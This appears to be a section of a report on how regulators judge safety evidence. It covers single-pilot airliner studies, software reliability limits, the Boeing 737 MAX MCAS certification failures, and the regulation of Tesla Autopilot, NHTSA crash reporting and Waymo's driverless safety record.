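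EASA commissioned a study of both ideas. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) covers the one-pilot cruise. The project team reviewed earlier research, interviewed people in the industry, conducted a large survey and ran two sets of experiments in realistic simulators. In an Airbus A320 simulator, they studied fatigue, boredom and grogginess after sleep. In an A350 simulator, crews dealt with normal flight and equipment failures. The concept they tested left one pilot alone for up to 150 minutes, including the time the other needed to wake up and join a briefing.

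One of the main problems was detecting when the lone pilot had become ill or fallen asleep. In an earlier simulation, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors are not yet as reliable as a second pilot, especially when the pilot being monitored is only partly impaired. Software can look for illogical commands, but a pilot may give none for a long time during the cruise.

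The sleeping pilot also needs time after waking to become useful. Earlier research suggested that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. In the experiments, pilots were supposed to stay out of decisions for 15 minutes after waking, but most found this hard in an emergency. The A320 experiment showed no effect of grogginess on crew performance after a rest ended early, but few pilots took part.

A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. In one A350 scenario, the pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the choice only after the second pilot returned to the cockpit. Toilet breaks are another problem, because healthy pilots need one a little more than every two hours on average and the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for longer than that.

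Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than saying that one pilot would be less safe. Part of the difficulty was that manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems that would help a lone pilot, so they could not estimate how well those systems would work. The burden of proof lay with those who wanted the change, which seems fair. They had not produced the evidence, although a manufacturer may have had commercial reasons to keep an unfinished design to itself.

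The current two-pilot arrangement is also less safe than it sounds. European rules already let a tired pilot nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, surveyed roughly 7,200 pilots, and more than three-quarters reported "microsleeps", brief lapses into sleep, according to Daleo (2026), in *Survey*. Pilots worried about fatigue may be more likely to answer the survey, and the association opposes smaller crews. If the result is roughly right, it gives both sides some support, because planned sleep could leave pilots better rested, but nobody else would be there to notice if a lone pilot nodded off.

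### The unions, the manufacturers and the regulators

EASA paused its work on single-pilot airliners in June 2025 and said that further research and new technology would have to come first, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025). The European Cockpit Association welcomed the finding and told the magazine FLYER that single-pilot airliners had stalled, at least for now. In *Safety Starts With 2*, the International Transport Workers' Federation calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and demands two pilots at every stage of every flight. No evidence could change that position, and a similar insistence on three engines would have ruled out ETOPS.

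AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) presents the pause as a response to union opposition and predicts that Airbus will continue its research. The unions may have had some influence, but the study gives technical reasons that would hold without their opposition, and EASA had already said in January 2025 that cockpits would need to change. EASA does not appear to have approved flying with one pilot during cruise by early December 2026. However, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is moving toward specific requirements for AI in aviation, and these could eventually cover some of the systems a lone pilot would need.

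For 40 years, the US FAA exempted certain Cessna Citation business jets from their two-pilot requirement, allowing them to fly with one. It ended the exemption in September 2026, affecting about 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026). The German report *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) attributes the decision to fatal accidents and widespread breaches of the exemption's conditions. These are small jets with much older cockpits, so we can infer little from the reversal about a future Airbus. But it shows that a permission can last for decades while many of its users ignore the conditions that made it acceptable.

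### What could be counted in a cockpit

The case for ETOPS was testable because an engine shutdown is a definite event that airlines record, and fleets fly enough hours to produce a meaningful number of them. From 1988, manufacturers also knew in advance what shutdown rate they had to meet. An engine runs much the same over Kansas as over the Atlantic, so years of ordinary flights were good evidence about ocean flights. Manufacturers modified the engines along the way, but mostly to fix faults identified from recorded shutdowns.

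The record of cockpit automation is harder to use in this way because airlines built it up with two pilots watching, and removing one changes the system. When one pilot corrects the other's mistake, the flight continues normally and there may be no record of the mistake. Nobody knows how many accidents the second pilot prevents, so the number a replacement system would have to prevent is also unknown.

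Simulators can supply some of the missing data, because researchers can give the same emergency to one pilot and to two and count the errors. The researchers would need far more crews than have taken part so far. Even if 300 lone pilots handled an emergency without a serious mistake, that would not rule out an error rate of 1 in 100. Regulators could also start with the naps that European rules already allow, and require airlines to record how often the pilot flying has to wake the other, and why. This would be a cautious first step, like the 75-minute flights in the Caribbean. But the systems that replaced the second pilot would depend heavily on software, whose failures are much harder to count than engine shutdowns.

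## Aircraft software and the 737 MAX

Airlines can count engine shutdowns because engines wear out and break. Software does not wear out, and any mistake in it is present from the first flight but does no harm until a particular combination of inputs triggers it, which may take an hour or fifty years. Regulators have therefore had to accept proof other than failure counts.

### The billion-hour problem

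Aviation authorities classify the possible failures of an aircraft's systems by how much harm they would cause, and require the more harmful ones to be rarer.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour | Objectives the software must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
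| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| Minor | Slight inconvenience | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |

The strictest figure comes from accident history. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system faults caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so each could occur no more than once per billion flight hours.

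For hardware, engineers can estimate such a rate from the measured failure rates of the parts. For software, they follow DO-178, a standard first published in 1982 by RTCA, an American body in which industry and regulators write technical standards together. The current revision, DO-178C, dates from 2011 and contains the objectives counted in the table, which concern how a company develops its software. For example, programmers must be able to trace every piece of code to a written requirement and must test every requirement. For the most critical software, someone other than the developer must check much of the work. DO-178 sets no failure rate because the committee that wrote it found no method it trusted for estimating one.

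In 1993 two NASA researchers explained why testing could not supply the number. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for this long before it failed:

10 hours ÷ 0.000000001 = 10 billion hours

With one copy on test, the first failure would take about 1.14 million years. Ten copies would take about 114,000 years, or a billion hours each, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below one in a billion per hour takes 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to fly that many hours, and nobody could update the software during that time.

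Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One was to measure how much a program improves as programmers fix its faults, then project that improvement forward. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

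The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are unrelated, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But people tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. ETOPS had the same weakness, since a shared cause could make both engines fail.

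Butler and Finelli concluded that regulators would have to lower the target or give up measuring whether software met it. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that the levels anyone could justify scientifically were "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014) was more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli's own figures suggest that measurement may be feasible for some systems. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each in a tenth of a second, the expected test takes about 16 months. Flight controls, however, take ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time.

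Under DO-178, regulators asked for evidence of careful work because nobody could produce the evidence they would have preferred, so the standard did not relax an earlier, stricter test. Evidence of careful work is still a weak part of the argument, since nobody has shown that meeting 71 objectives instead of 62 makes software 10,000 times more reliable, as the table implies it does. A program can also meet every objective and be dangerous if its requirements were wrong.

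DO-178 lets a company offer service history in place of some of the usual evidence if the regulator agrees. The company has to show that the software stayed much the same, that users reported its faults reliably, and that the new aircraft will use it in similar conditions. These requirements nearly match the definition of a warranted relaxation. Service history is most useful where the stakes are lower, because a successful product might well accumulate the 300,000 hours without a failure needed to support a rate of 1 in 100,000, but not the 3 billion needed for 1 in a billion.

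### An approval inherited from 1967

The FAA approved the original Boeing 737 in 1967. In 2012 Boeing applied to add the 737 MAX, a version with larger and more efficient engines, to that approval. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee.

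Under the FAA's changed-product rule, a manufacturer must show that the parts it changes, and any parts those changes affect, meet current requirements. The rest of the aircraft can keep its existing approval. The manufacturer may also follow an older requirement where meeting the current one would be impractical or add little safety.

There is a good case for this rule. Parts that have flown for decades have a record that no new part can match. If manufacturers had to prove the whole aircraft again for every improvement, they would have a reason to keep selling old designs unchanged. AI developers use similar reasoning when they compare a new model with an earlier one.

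After the two MAX crashes, the FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had approved the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the changed-product rule, but that the rule was too narrow. The MAX had the same angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air, as its predecessor, the 737 NG. The rule did not require a new examination of the sensors because none of Boeing's changes altered or affected them. But the sensors fed a new function called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. A faulty sensor could set off false warnings on the NG, but on the MAX it could also cause MCAS to push the nose down. The sensors' long service history was real evidence, but it came from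 aircraft in which a faulty sensor could do less harm.

The FAA also let Boeing leave out a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots decide which warning to deal with first. Such systems had been common on newly approved designs since 1982. Boeing argued that adding one would be impractical and expensive, and that differences between the NG and the MAX could confuse pilots. The second argument depended on MAX pilots already knowing the NG. But some airlines buying the MAX had never bought a 737 before, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight that crashed had gone straight to the MAX.

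### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

The MAX's engines changed how the aircraft handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing designed MCAS to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. When the angle of attack became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose.

Boeing first intended MCAS for tight turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled unacceptably at low speed as it approached a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. In March 2016 the programme's managers approved a stronger version, which could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of about 0.6.

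Boeing's safety assessment covered revision C of the software's requirements, which applied only to high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the software after revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need for another analysis.

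Boeing's classification of MCAS failures also reduced the proof it needed. Boeing rated an unwanted activation outside normal flight conditions as hazardous, which limited the allowed probability to 1 in 10 million. It assumed that the aircraft would be in such conditions only 1 in 1,000 of the time, so the system itself could fail at a rate of 1 in 10,000 and still meet the limit. The reviewers thought the FAA had meant the 1-in-1,000 figure for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation.

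According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". A failure in the top class, "catastrophic", has to be 10,000 times rarer than a major one, and no single fault may be able to cause it, however unlikely the fault. If Boeing had rated unwanted activation as catastrophic, it could not have let MCAS rely on one sensor at a time.

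The lower rating depended on how pilots would respond. FAA guidance for test flights often allows a pilot one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing expected a pilot to correct easily. It would reach the full 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. Boeing also assumed that pilots would completely undo each activation, so repeated activations would be no worse than one.

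The reviewers found no studies to support the FAA's figures. The three-second allowance dated from decades earlier, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Pilots had less reason to watch closely once autopilots became more reliable, so the assumption of constant monitoring became less realistic as the technology became more familiar. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the problem.

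### What the FAA knew

The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to a unit of about 1,500 people inside Boeing. Forty-five FAA staff supervised the unit, 24 of them engineers, with two technical staff assigned to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes. The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS-related safety documents for itself, but later delegated that too.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS. Boeing had briefed some FAA staff, but the information was scattered among documents and went to groups that did not work together. Some certification documents never described the low-speed version. The reviewers thought FAA engineers who understood MCAS would probably have asked for a separate analysis, because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a new way. They believed closer FAA involvement would probably have produced a safer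 design.

The House Transportation Committee was harsher, because it had emails and internal records that showed what Boeing's employees knew. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In 2015 one of the authorised employees asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing went ahead with the single-sensor design, and the FAA did not hear of the concern.

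On 30 March 2016, hours after its managers had approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. Prosecutors charged one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

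Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that the committee's Republicans called the House report "partisan". The report's language is stronger than the technical review's, but both investigations found that the redesign was not properly assessed and that the FAA did not understand what it was approving.

### Two crashes in five months

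On 28 October 2018, a newly installed sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave a false reading on a flight to Jakarta, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to switch off electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser or the switches.

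The next morning the same aircraft took off as flight 610, with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The House Transportation Committee took this sequence from the Indonesian investigators' final report, and also noted that the captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s. He could not have learned about MCAS from that experience, because earlier 737s did not have it and Boeing had left it out of the manual.

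The FAA told pilots how to respond to a similar failure, but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a software change. In December 2018 the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings soon after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people.

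Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS in their final report in 2022. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but objected that they had paid too little attention to the crew, who in its view could have recovered by following existing procedures. The NTSB may be right that recovery was possible. But Boeing had counted on an ordinary crew doing this within seconds, amid several other alarms, and on two flights the crew did not manage it.

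By then the MAX had made roughly half a million flights. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, airliners worldwide averaged one fatal crash every 2.5 to 3 million flights, so the MAX's rate was at least ten times the average. It had flown for 17 months without a fatal crash before the first one.

### Familiarity, competition and concealment

Familiarity seems to explain some of what went wrong. FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX qualified as a version of the 737. Boeing reused parts of the NG's safety assessment without properly checking that they still applied. Its engineers did not consider MCAS "new or novel", partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had it. But the tanker's version, unlike the MAX's, compared two sensors. The reviewers thought Boeing should have presented MCAS to the FAA as a novel feature.

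According to the House Transportation Committee, Boeing employees decided at a meeting in June 2013 to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function called speed trim, because presenting it as new might bring a "greater certification and training impact". The description was not exactly false, since MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. But familiarity does not explain the decision, because employees who simply took the system for granted would not have needed a plan to make it look familiar.

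Boeing also had strong commercial reasons to avoid extra work. Airbus was already selling a more efficient version of its A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft. The MAX's managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012 the programme cut 2,000 hours of electronics testing to save money. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a rebate of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

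Competition therefore seems to have given Boeing a reason to present new technology as old, and the rules for familiar designs seem to have let it do so. Manufacturers have this incentive whenever a regulator asks for less proof of old technology. Concealment then kept the FAA from correcting the mistake. The standard of proof eroded, because Boeing and the FAA relied on evidence from a weaker version of MCAS and an older aircraft. But engineers growing too comfortable with the 737 does not fully explain the failure.

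### The case for delegation

Most aviation authorities delegate certification work, because the people who know most about a new aircraft usually work for the company that designed it. The FAA would struggle to hire enough specialists to replace Boeing's 1,500, and the new hires would know less about the design at first. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the FAA could safely delegate a great deal if it had enough experienced engineers to supervise the work.

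The accident record is also impressive. The worldwide crash rate was low, and US airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. This is good evidence that the whole system worked well, but weaker evidence for the form of delegation used on the MAX. Many of the airliners behind that record had won approval before 2009, under a system in which the FAA itself chose and supervised individual engineers at Boeing. Under the newer system, Boeing chose the engineers, and they reported to its managers.

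In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who did work for the FAA said they had felt "undue pressure". Boeing's procedures also required them to try to settle a problem within the company before taking it to the FAA's experts. Congress and manufacturers had both wanted the FAA to delegate more of its work, and a law signed just over three weeks before the Lion Air crash directed the agency to make fuller use of delegation.

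Ending delegation would not have guaranteed independent judgment either. In February 2019, FAA engineers rejected Boeing's plan to remove copper foil that protected the 787's wings from lightning. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later, according to the House Transportation Committee. By then Boeing had built about 40 sets of wings without the foil.

### Tighter rules and the return of some authority

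The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and let it fly again in November 2020. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and MCAS's repeated commands as the second. The new version of MCAS compares readings from both sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. The FAA also began requiring simulator training for MAX pilots.

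In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA approves the company employees who act on its behalf, and the law forbids their managers to interfere with that work. The agency must check the assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates findings on critical design features. These provisions address the main failures in the approval of MCAS, though the disclosure rule still depends on a company recognising and admitting that a system is critical.

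Some of the tightening took much longer. In 2001 an advisory group recommended updating the FAA's rule on system safety assessments. The Joint Authorities Technical Review later complained that the delay let manufacturers use "geriatric guidance". The FAA issued the new rule in 2024.

Congress also softened one of its own requirements. The 2020 law gave manufacturers two years to win approval for any remaining aircraft without a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing was going to miss the deadline for two more versions of the MAX, and in December 2022 Congress lifted it. In exchange, Boeing had to add another check on the angle of attack and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings. Lawmakers could defend the change as keeping the cockpits of the MAX family alike, which was also the original argument for omitting the alerting system.

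The FAA has been more careful in returning authority over finished aircraft to Boeing. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. According to the FAA (2025), Boeing could again issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft from 29 September 2025, with Boeing and the agency issuing them in alternate weeks. This freed inspectors to spend more time watching aircraft being built.

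The FAA (2026) reported that over eight months of alternating weeks, inspections found comparable production problems whether Boeing or the agency was issuing the certificates. On 20 July 2026 the agency returned this work to Boeing for all MAX and 787 aircraft, while continuing its own inspections and audits. This relaxation appears to be warranted because the evidence came from the same factories and the same kind of work, although the agency published no figures and Boeing knew it was being evaluated.

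The comparison covered only whether Boeing had built each aircraft to an approved design. The Lion Air and Ethiopian crashes resulted from a fault in the design, which checking certificates on alternate weeks would not have found. In May 2025 the FAA had also renewed Boeing's wider delegation programme for three years. To test Boeing's judgment about designs in the same way, the agency would have to assess some of Boeing's safety analyses independently and compare the conclusions. That would take many more engineers than inspecting finished aircraft.

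## Driver assistance and driverless cars

An aircraft maker needs the regulator's approval before it can sell a new model, but in the United States a carmaker certifies for itself that its cars meet the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards and order a recall if it finds a defect. The standards cover features such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, but not automated driving. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) point out that a self-driving car could meet all of them and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall".

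Engineers grade driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5, and NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) uses the same scale. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can control steering and speed at the same time, but the driver must always watch the road. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, and the person at the wheel must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo robotaxi, needs no driver within certain areas and conditions. Nobody has built a Level 5 car, which could drive itself anywhere.

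The maker of a Level 2 driver-assistance system can argue that the driver will catch the system's mistakes, so the evidence has to cover what drivers really do. For a Level 4 driverless car, the evidence has to show that the car is safe without a driver.

### Approval before sale under UN rules

In Europe, and in most other countries that follow United Nations vehicle rules, an authority has to approve a type of car before anyone can sell it, so the maker bears the burden of proof. UN Regulation 157, which member countries adopted in June 2020, was the first to cover a Level 3 system. It allowed automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, which in practice meant motorway traffic jams. In June 2022 the same countries agreed to raise the limit to 130 km/h and allow automatic lane changes.

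Experience can hardly have justified the higher limit. Honda had leased out 100 cars with a similar system in Japan, and Mercedes had started selling its own system in Germany only a month earlier. Driving in traffic jams is also poor evidence of how a system performs at high speed, since a car braking equally hard needs 4.7 times as much distance to stop from 130 km/h as from 60 km/h. The amended rule did require sensors to detect obstacles farther ahead at higher speeds, much as the FAA had required more reliable engines for twin-engine airliners on longer routes. But the FAA had also wanted a year of service first.

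Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, requires cars with driver assistance to monitor whether the driver is paying attention and to warn a driver who is not. American federal standards have no such requirement.

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed to come true, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will need a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and a plan for monitoring cars after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They must also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully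 autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that the manufacturer must show that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

The forum adopted two versions, one for countries that approve cars before sale and one that countries with self-certification can also use. The approval version is not yet in force. Under a United Nations notice (2026), countries have six months to block it, until at least late January 2027. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but warned against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology".

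### Autopilot and the recall of two million cars

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after 11 reports of Teslas on Autopilot hitting parked emergency vehicles, according to Fortune (2024). By the time it finished in April 2024, the agency had examined 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) explains that investigators set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, the other driver was at fault, or Autopilot was off or irrelevant. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck something an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 145 the car left a slippery road, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. Foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to contribute to at least 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people.

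NHTSA concluded that drivers trusted Autopilot too much because it did much of the driving and only weakly checked that they were paying attention. Like airline pilots using autopilot, drivers who have gone months without trouble are less likely to stay alert. Familiarity can therefore weaken the case that the system is safe, even if the regulator's standard never changes.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, and sent them a software update with more prominent warnings. Tesla did not accept the analysis by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). When NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the update worked. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune that he "struggled to believe that there's a lot of analysis" behind the remedy. Part of the update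 did nothing unless the driver turned it on. By January 2026 about 99% of the cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure does not measure whether drivers now pay more attention.

The recall came more than two years after the investigation began, and Autopilot remained in use throughout, as is usual under self-certification. NHTSA closed another investigation, into Teslas that braked suddenly for no visible reason, because of a "low demonstrated hazard", but noted that this was not a finding that the cars had no defect.

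### The crash-reporting order and its 2025 amendment

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving Level 2 or more advanced systems. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles* (2021), the agency wanted more information about new technologies. The order set a higher standard than before, and it produced evidence. Of the 467 relevant Autopilot crashes, 421 appeared in reports under the order or in the media, and only 12 in complaints from car owners.

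NHTSA relaxed the order in April 2025, with effect from June.

| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest deadline for serious crashes | One day | Five days |
| Minor crashes, Levels 3 to 5 | Any property damage | Damage over $1,000, or the car hit something or crashed alone |
| Level 2 crashes in which a car needed towing but nobody went to hospital and no airbag opened | Reportable | Usually not reportable |
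| Months without a crash | Company had to say so | No report |

Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* says the amendment "significantly eases" some duties but keeps the basic structure, after rumours that the government would scrap the order. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will now spend 19,208 hours a year on these reports, down from 31,319. NHTSA attributes part of the saving to the industry's "familiarity and experience with these reports", which means practice at filling in forms rather than confidence in the cars.

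NHTSA also says that, after thousands of reports, it has found that it rarely learns much about defects from minor collisions. That is a sensible reason to stop collecting reports of them, and the agency is well placed to know, though it gave no figures. The reason does not apply to Level 2 crashes that leave a car undriveable. NHTSA also reversed one of its cuts, restoring the postal code to the reporting form in September 2025 after removing it in June, according to Waymo, which needs locations to compare its cars with local drivers.

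In 2026 NHTSA asked for comments before renewing its authority to collect the crash reports. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory reporting essential. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, wanted five business days to report serious crashes instead of five calendar days. Others asked for mileage figures, reports of near misses, or independent checks on what companies submit. NHTSA turned all of them down. It regards the reporting order as an early-warning system for defects, says it can ask for mileage during an investigation, and fears that verification would delay the reports.

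The argument about delay is weak, because NHTSA could take the reports first and check a sample later. It already has reason to check them. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The reporting order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation.

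### How many miles would be enough?

In 2013 American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they were no worse. If *R* is the chance of getting through one mile without a death and *C* is the confidence required, the number of miles is

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million

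The rule of three applies here too, with miles in place of shuttle flights. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years without a death to show that the cars match the human fatality rate. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so fewer than 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that they match the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

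The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes no deaths. With one death the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 578 million. A fleet with a true death rate one-fifth of the human rate would still have only a 55% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for showing a 20% improvement over human drivers, and proposes a method for fleets with up to ten fatal crashes.

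One safety researcher objected, in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that these calculations treat a car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, so it is more useful to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have. This approach is more realistic, but it relies heavily on that earlier confidence, which usually comes from the developer. Kalra and Paddock proposed developing other methods of testing and writing regulations that could change as the evidence came in.

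### What Waymo's mileage shows

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. That is just short of the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock's test requires, but Waymo's record includes a death. In January 2025 a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the death still counts because the human death rate also includes people whose drivers did nothing wrong. The national rate is also the wrong comparison, because it includes freeways and Waymo's results so far do not. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

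The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Miles without a driver | Up to | Serious-injury or fatal crashes | Crashes with an airbag deployed | Crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million | December 2025 | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
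| 220 million | March 2026 | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 271 million | June 2026 | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

The first row comes from Waymo's update at 170 million miles and the second from Waymo (2026). In an earlier paper covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and the latest figure is 93%.

The 95% reduction in the last row means that Waymo's cars had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report, so a few may be missing, but even with five more the reduction would be 86%. The figure for all injuries uses a human crash rate that was adjusted upward, because people don't report about a third of their injury crashes to the police. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be roughly 74%.

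Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, got similar results with their own method. They read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers. They had 81% fewer injury crashes. Because there were only 64 crashes, the true overall reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

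IIHS could do this only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. In the same data, Cruise had 50 police-reportable crashes and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 10, but nobody can calculate their crash rates without the mileage.

David Harkey, the president of IIHS, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer "on a limited scale", but says the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

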